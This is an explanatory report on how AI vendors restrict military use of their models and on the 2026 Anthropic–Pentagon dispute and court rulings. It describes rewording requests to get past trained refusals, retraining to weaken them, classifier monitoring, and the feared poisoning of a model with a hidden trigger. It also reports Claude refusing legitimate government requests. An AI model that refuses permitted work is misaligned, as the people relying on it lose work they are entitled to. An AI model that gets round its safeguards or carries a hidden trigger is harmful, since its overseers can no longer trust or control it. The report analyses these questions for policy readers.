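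Ukraine had no choice about the locks on the weapons it inherited. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the third largest nuclear stockpile in the world. It had physical control of the weapons but could not use them, because Moscow held the codes and ran the command system. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The codes were only one reason for that decision, as Ukraine also received security assurances and economic help. Ukraine had a large missile industry, so its engineers might have been able to replace the locks eventually. But without the codes, it could not use the weapons immediately, and trying to replace the locks would have been slow and expensive and would have alarmed Moscow and Washington. Ukraine's position resembled the one Pakistan wanted to avoid, in which a state holds its own weapons but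 another government decides whether they work.

### What the users stood to gain

Users mostly accepted locks when the locks let them do something else they wanted. In Europe, locks let the services spread their weapons out and get more of them. At the Minuteman bases, locks let Strategic Air Command employ fewer people. The command had ignored much the same protection for years when its only benefit was a lower risk of a launch that the command thought its own discipline would prevent.

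The danger also varied from case to case, so it is hard to say how much the benefit alone mattered. Foreign troops surrounded the weapons in Europe, while the Navy's were under the sea, so a planner who considered only the danger would also have locked the European weapons first. Minuteman is the better test because the command's staffing plans changed in 1977, while the missiles stayed in the same silos and the threat to them did not obviously change.

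Outside the United States, other pressures may matter more. Arceneaux (2019) studies India, Pakistan and South Africa in *Beyond the Rubicon* and criticises earlier scholars for generalising from the American experience. He argues that a state's control over its weapons depends on whether it faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to its government are, and how independent its military is. Like Narang, he asks when leaders give their forces the ability to use the weapons.

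A state with a stronger neighbour has reason to release its unlock codes early in a crisis, before an attack can cut off the units, but a government that fears a coup has reason to hold them back. Pakistan has had to worry about both. A foreign kill switch would make the first problem worse, while a lock of Pakistan's own design would at least let it decide when to release the codes.

Only users with enough standing could refuse the locks outright. The US Navy was able to do so for three decades, the British services could refuse Zuckerman, and Pakistan could refuse as a sovereign state. Strategic Air Command was in a weaker position because the Secretary of Defense wanted locks on its missiles and could overrule it. But it controlled the panels and wrote the checklists, so it could formally accept the locks and still keep its crews able to fire.

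That was arguably more dangerous than an open refusal. McNamara thought the missiles were already protected, so he had no reason to insist on an effective lock, more guards or stricter rules. Any launch officer at the bases could have told him the setting on the panel.

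## How are restrictions on military AI written and enforced?

An AI vendor may have no equivalent of McNamara's launch officers to ask how the Pentagon uses its model, because the most sensitive work takes place on classified networks that most of the vendor's staff cannot access. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Vendors can write limits into a contract, build them into the model, or control where the model runs, and each method lets them see different things about how the customer uses it.

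### Contract terms and "any lawful use"

A contract can ban any use the parties can describe, including uses that no software could recognise. Vendors usually put the bans in a usage policy, which they can loosen themselves. Until 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses outright, and in 2025 Google dropped its ban on surveillance and on technology meant mainly to injure people.

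Enforcement is the weak point of restrictions on military AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. But OpenAI could only do so after a forbidden use had happened and the company had found out about it. Termination would also take the model away from units that had done nothing wrong.

The Pentagon wants no such bans in its contracts. Hegseth ordered this in a six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Most of the strategy is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not do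 what people intend.

On responsible AI, he directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The term doesn't change the law, so an officer who used a model to plan an illegal attack would still be breaking the law of war. But the vendor loses the right to object to a lawful use it dislikes. Where the law is unclear, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a use is legal, and the vendor may never learn that the question came up.

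The Pentagon also wants vendors to observe its own limits. The same paragraph of the strategy rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on this in October 2026.

### Refusals trained into the model

Adding an "any lawful use" clause to a contract does not change the model. Developers train a model to decline some requests by rewarding it for declining similar ones. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the model's weights, so there is no separate part to switch off. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

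Refusals trained into a model work as well on a classified network as anywhere else, because they do not require a connection to the vendor or knowledge of who the customer is. However, the model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one, and a user can sometimes get a forbidden request through by rewording it. Anyone who has the model's weights, including the vendor, can also weaken the refusals with more training.

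The Pentagon has tried to reduce how often AI models refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which the Pentagon and OpenAI signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract with the same version number.

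OpenAI replied that the phrase came from a Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The Pentagon had not released the correct version when the article appeared in September.

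OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause's wording, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean something narrower. An air force has little use for a model that will not discuss airstrikes at all, and a vendor could remove that refusal while keeping others.

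### Classifiers

A classifier is a second program that reads requests to the model, its answers, or both, and scores them for signs of a banned use. The operator can set it up so that a high score blocks the exchange, alerts a person or just leaves a record. The vendor can update a classifier much faster than it can retrain the model.

If banned requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a military network handles 100,000 requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones will flag nine bad requests and about 100 good ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged requests will be legitimate. These mistakes take up some of a reviewer's time if the classifier only records requests, but they could delay an operation if it blocks them.

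A classifier also processes the text of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. The same request to rank twenty vehicles by how likely they are to carry weapons might come from an analyst who will check the answer, or from software that will attack the first vehicle on the list. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, the vendor would need to know how the model's answers are used.

### Where the model runs

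If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, every request passes through equipment it controls, so the vendor can run classifiers, keep records and cut off a customer. If the customer runs a copy on its own network, the vendor sees only what the customer chooses to share. Classified work often falls in between, as with Claude Gov, which ran on partner companies' platforms.

OpenAI's classified deployment is "cloud-only", meaning the model runs in a data centre and not on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other protections around the model, and that this lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. How independent these checks are depends on who operates the data centres and which records OpenAI's staff can take out of them, but OpenAI did not explain either.

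The government has since moved against this kind of vendor control. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders national security agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

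A classifier that blocks a request prevents a use, and an update that makes the classifier stricter arguably modifies the system. It is unclear how that fits with the "full discretion" over its safety stack that OpenAI announced in February. The two may be compatible if the government approves the updates, but OpenAI would then have less than full discretion.

### Vendor staff with clearances

A vendor can also place staff with the military. OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the military, and for cleared safety researchers to be "in the loop". Unlike a classifier, a person can ask what an answer is for.

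The contract papers show that these engineers also help government employees install and use the system, and that the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting. Engineers may be slow to report a commander when their job is to make the system useful to him.

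Secrecy also limits cleared engineers. An engineer who sees a forbidden use cannot describe it to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people who would decide whether to end the contract. The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive in a letter that harmful use might occur without their knowledge because the work was classified. OpenAI has not published what its staff may do if they object to a request. The February contract has a section called "System Oversight" that might explain this, but the Pentagon blacked out the whole section before releasing the contract.

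### Removing a capability

The remaining method is to make the model worse at the forbidden task by leaving relevant material out of its training. Suppose a company leaves out material on cyberattacks, and the new model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test when it would otherwise have scored 90.

The removal would raise the share of the test that the model fails from 10 to 20 per cent, but the model could still do most of it. Hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which the company would want to keep. If the company published the weights, it could not stop others from trying to train the missing knowledge back in.

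Removing a capability from a model suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but it would do little to enforce the two bans that Anthropic wants. A model that can track a foreign official through phone records can track an American the same way, and leaving material out of its training cannot remove one ability without the other.

The table compares the methods. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because OpenAI's account of its safeguards does not cover a lost connection.

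| Method | Who can lift it | What the vendor can see of classified use | If the link to the vendor is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Vendor and customer together; the customer can also break them | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | The terms still apply, but a breach is harder to discover |
| Trained refusals | The vendor, or anyone else who holds the weights; a user can sometimes get round them | Nothing | The model still refuses |
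| Classifiers | Whoever operates them | Flagged requests, if the records reach the vendor | A local classifier keeps working but goes out of date; one on the vendor's computers stops, and the model may stop with it |
| Hosting by the vendor | The vendor, by handing over a copy | Potentially all requests, subject to secrecy rules | The customer loses the model |
| Hosting on the customer's network | The customer largely controls the system already | Only what the customer shares | The model keeps working without updates |
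| Cleared vendor staff | The customer, by withdrawing access; the vendor, by recalling them | What the customer lets them see | Staff on site can carry on, with less support |
| Capability removal | Anyone with the weights and suitable training material | Nothing | The capability is still missing or weakened |

The methods that still work when communications fail, such as trained refusals, don't let the vendor see how the customer uses the model. The vendor can monitor use best if it hosts the model itself, but a unit in the field would then lose the model when its communications failed.

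### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, as Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The next day the company published three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It argued that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies for national security work, while its own agreement added cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff.

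The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a weapon, the clause does not prohibit the system from directing it. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require human approval.

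The original surveillance clause banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it could still allow monitoring with some constraint. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data that the government buys. Covering bought data was an improvement because that was the gap in the law that worried Amodei.

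The new clause still has weaknesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could mean that the ban does not cover a search of foreign messages that also collects Americans' messages by accident. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it bans only what those laws already ban. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The contract wording OpenAI quoted does not include that promise.

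The Intercept, which discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the drafting "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". This is close to true for weapons, which the March amendment did not mention. It is less fair on surveillance, because the amended clause appears to ban some things that the law allows.

OpenAI's first of two replies on weapons is that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published text only partly supports this. Its testing requirement cites the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by date, but its clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date.

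The other reply is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only deployment does not allow. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reason to doubt this, although it is not about OpenAI. It argues that the decision to strike is made in the software that gathers sensor data, chooses targets and directs drones, and that this software will soon be able to do so without a human operator. Such software can run in a data centre rather than on the weapon.

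Most of today's drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and a model in the cloud could in principle replace the operator. An enemy could jam the link, so the system would be less useful than one with the model on board. Cloud hosting therefore makes OpenAI's model a poor choice for many autonomous weapons, but it does not rule out such weapons.

### The other vendors

The four companies started from similar positions. In July 2025 the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Under its agreement, each company shares forecasts of the risks that future models may pose. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest because the companies are judging the dangers of their own products.

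Their terms diverged when the Pentagon wanted the models on classified networks. Anthropic kept its two bans. DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals for those networks with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle, for a total of eight, and quotes the announcement's phrase "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but a Pentagon official said at the time that some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts.

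Much less is public about Google and xAI. By September 2026 the Pentagon had not released their contracts for classified networks. The earlier documents it did release contain nothing like OpenAI's "System Oversight" section, though that may only be because they mostly concern the prototypes of 2025. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that an unnamed contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The clearest public fact about xAI is that the Pentagon plans to put its model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano describe in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

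As of late 2026, Anthropic has the firmest published bans, and OpenAI has described the most technical safeguards. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether Google's and xAI's terms restrict anything that the law doesn't.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The main policy document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which first appeared in 2012. It binds the armed services and the rest of the department, but not vendors. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do.

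The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That is looser than requiring human control of each attack, which is why OpenAI's clause may ban so little. For example, an officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley has exercised judgment, even though the drone picks the tank.

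The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires weapons with autonomous functions to be tested rigorously in realistic conditions. Army Recognition's *US DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* explains that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

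Under this definition, a language model is not an autonomous weapon if it suggests targets to an officer who then decides whether to attack. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. If people approved each strike, the directive's senior review would not have applied to the model. CSIS wants the Pentagon to define autonomous weapons so that they explicitly include software that selects targets and commands weapons on its own. That definition would cover more systems, but still not software that only gives advice.

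The directive's safeguards depend on people having the time and means to apply them. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Business of Military AI* found that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians. It also questioned whether the department can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor them properly. Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". Because the directive is departmental policy, not statute, the new board could apparently waive parts of it. A provision of the defence act for 2026 covers notification of waivers under the directive and legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

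Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean quite different things. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026 without any public sign of a new version. The January 2023 text is the latest known version, and OpenAI's contract cites it by date.

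## What has the Pentagon objected to in AI restrictions, and what have the courts decided?

The Pentagon used Claude for about two years under usage restrictions that it later called a threat to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's records show no official raising a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026. By then the President had banned the company's products from the federal government.

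### From contract to ban

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement kept the company's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month review.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. From December to early March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In January Amodei wrote that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its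 operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was too important to lose.

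Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies acted within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

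The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth made determinations under two statutes that give him similar powers. Each statute has its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, after it had sued.

The Pentagon's chief information officer also issued a memorandum ordering the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline in early September. The District Court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the appeals opinion, gives 6 March. Press reports at the time said the memorandum allowed exemptions for critical missions, but the District Court's description does not mention any.

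In court the government described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon prohibited this by some other means. It is hard to see how that would be safe if Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

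### A model that might refuse in combat

Officers who rely on a tool stop preparing to work without it. If Claude summarises a headquarters' intelligence reports every day, the staff who did that job will move elsewhere, and nobody would be ready to take over if Claude refused in the middle of a battle. Nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse, and a vendor might also withdraw the model. Lemnitzer made a similar complaint about nuclear weapon locks in 1962.

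The D.C. Circuit took this worry seriously because Claude had refused government users' requests before. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic responded that, apart from the dispute over terms, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in California had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial model. Some refusals there are unsurprising, since the agency routinely asks questions about dangerous germs that would be alarming from almost anyone else. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the District Court found no sign that the agency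 was unhappy with the result.

That incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions. But Anthropic's record cannot show that Claude Gov will never refuse a legitimate order in an unfamiliar situation, and wars produce many such situations. Testing on military tasks would provide better evidence than a general assurance, and the Pentagon already tests models this way before approving them.

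Neither side proposed cutting the troops off from Anthropic's services immediately. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one, and Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months.

Anthropic's case for banning autonomous weapons is also based on the model's unreliability. Amodei would presumably agree with Katsas that the model was "still unpredictable". Anthropic concluded that nobody should let it fire weapons by itself, whereas the Pentagon decided it could not trust the company.

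### The missile question

In the dispute's best-known exchange, according to a February 2026 Washington Post report, Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A Pentagon official said Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

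Michael's sworn account, as the District Court describes it, is more general. He said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. In his memorandum of 2 March, he had gone further and accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and treated the call as part of an offer to make exceptions.

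The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic had approved missile defence in advance, the Pentagon would not need to call Anthropic when people controlled the interceptors. But an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and a defence that had to react faster than people can might fire without anyone approving each shot. That could fall under the ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would then need an exception.

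Requiring a telephone call for an exception is a poor arrangement for a nuclear attack, whoever proposed it, because it would add a private company to the release path when communications are least reliable. Written permission for missile defence, agreed in peacetime, would avoid the problem, and Anthropic says it had given permission. No recording or minutes of the conversation are public, so the public can't tell which account is more accurate.

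### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

The Pentagon's political objection, which applies whether or not Claude works, is that a private company should not limit how the military lawfully uses AI. Voters can remove a President, Congress can cut off money for a programme, and courts can stop an illegal one, but nobody elected Amodei. If each vendor could forbid lawful uses it disliked, the armed forces would work under a mix of company rules that no public body had approved and that a company could change. Trump and Hegseth both put this much more angrily, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

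Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the argument more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor that a mission depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

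The Pentagon has also said that it wants neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by WFMD. On that view, Anthropic's bans block nothing the Pentagon plans to do and only transfer the decision to Anthropic. The same statement can also support Anthropic, because a customer gives up little by agreeing not to do something it has no plans to do. But plans and officials change, so both sides were bargaining over what a later Secretary might want.

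Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He presented the bans as terms of sale that a customer could decline.

This is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that its crane cannot safely lift more than ten tonnes, which doesn't set policy for the building site. His worry about surveillance is partly technical too, because he thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also thought existing law allows too much surveillance, and the Pentagon has a fair point that Congress should decide such questions.

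The usual remedy is to buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has since done. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship gradually through normal procurement. Instead, the Pentagon used a law it has rarely invoked. The objection to a private veto is a good reason not to renew a contract, but to justify a ban, the Pentagon had to argue that Anthropic was dangerous as well as inconvenient.

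### Could Anthropic alter or switch off a deployed model?

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contains all of the government's original reasoning. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He wrote that the Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also mentioned "drift", the possibility that the model would get worse as Anthropic added new data.

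In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had submitted sworn evidence from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that Anthropic cannot access a finished model after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model's weights do not change in use, so it cannot drift. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.

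| Question | Anthropic's sworn evidence | The government's position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic see what the Pentagon asks Claude? | No | Offered no evidence that it can |
| Can Anthropic change or switch off a model already on a Pentagon system? | No | Offered no evidence that it can; said real-time access was not its "true concern" |
| Could the model now in use contain hidden faults? | The Pentagon tested it on realistic tasks before approving it | Did not claim that its audit had found any tampering |
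| Could a future model contain hidden faults? | The Pentagon tests each replacement and decides whether to install it | Yes; Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version |

The District Court therefore treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into deployed models. The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in that finding. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have disputed the evidence if it was wrong.

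The government's remaining claim was about poisoning. A company could train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase or situation, and then to give subtly bad advice. Ordinary tests might miss this because testers would have to guess the trigger. Pakistan similarly feared hidden sabotage in American nuclear weapon locks. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". She was right on this point, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it might do.

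But this concern applies to every vendor. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. It said the difference was trust, which Anthropic had lost through its behaviour in the negotiations and the press. A vendor planning sabotage, however, would have good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. Open disagreement over a contract is therefore weak evidence of a plan for sabotage, and the government offered no other evidence that Anthropic had one.

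A vendor can also influence a model openly, by training it before delivery to refuse certain requests. The appeals court gave this influence much more weight than the District Court did.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the District Court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she granted Anthropic judgment on most of its claims. Her ruling covered Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's announcement to contractors and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, a law about national security systems.

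Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

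The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm.
- Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute had reached the newspapers.
- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
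- Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, in sensitive areas.

She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

Lin also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The section addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which she read to mean hidden attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work. The rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

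Lin ruled against Anthropic on some issues. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

### The appeals court ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered Anthropic's case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. In *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, Miller (2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed its decision in early June and upheld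 it.

On 25 September the same three judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 Act. He cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, the tasks those restrictions had stopped, and a recent disagreement over whether the two bans covered an overseas military operation. He wrote that this disagreement had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

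Lin had examined what seems to be the same disagreement and found little substance in it. In her account, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to another software company. The record did not show whether the executive's concern was technical, moral or legal. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation he had no objection to it.

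The judges were asking different questions about the incident. Lin wanted a reason to believe that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and one executive's question was not a reason. Katsas needed only a reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would perform, which is much easier to find. The wording of the two laws explains part of the gap:

| | District Court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
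|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, introduce unwanted functions maliciously, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No; it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
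| Was the procedure fair? | No; Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes; the Pentagon gave prompt notice and then a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | The designation and the wider ban are unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The courts also disagreed about speech, and different wording cannot explain that, since both applied the same First Amendment to the same dispute. One reason may be that Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which went far beyond choosing a supplier and were full of insults, while the appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion. Even so, Lin thought the Pentagon acted mainly because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court thought it acted because the company refused to sign the Pentagon's terms.

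Judge Karen Henderson dissented, disputing the majority's view of what counts as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 Act. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority's reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, a commentary for the legal site Lawfare. He writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

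Much seems to depend on the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Read alone, it could cover any supplier that designs its product to refuse certain tasks. But it ends a list about sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, and judges often interpret a general phrase by the examples before it. On that reading, the manipulation would also have to be hostile, so Anthropic's openly stated restrictions would probably not qualify.

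Supporters of the decision see it as common sense about military supply. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes it to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Few dispute that. Lin said much the same, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. The disagreement is over whether the Pentagon may also bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, and apply a label to Anthropic that Congress wrote with saboteurs in mind.

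A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge against the Pentagon, though they wouldn't necessarily accept the company's two bans in a contract.

### The request for a rehearing

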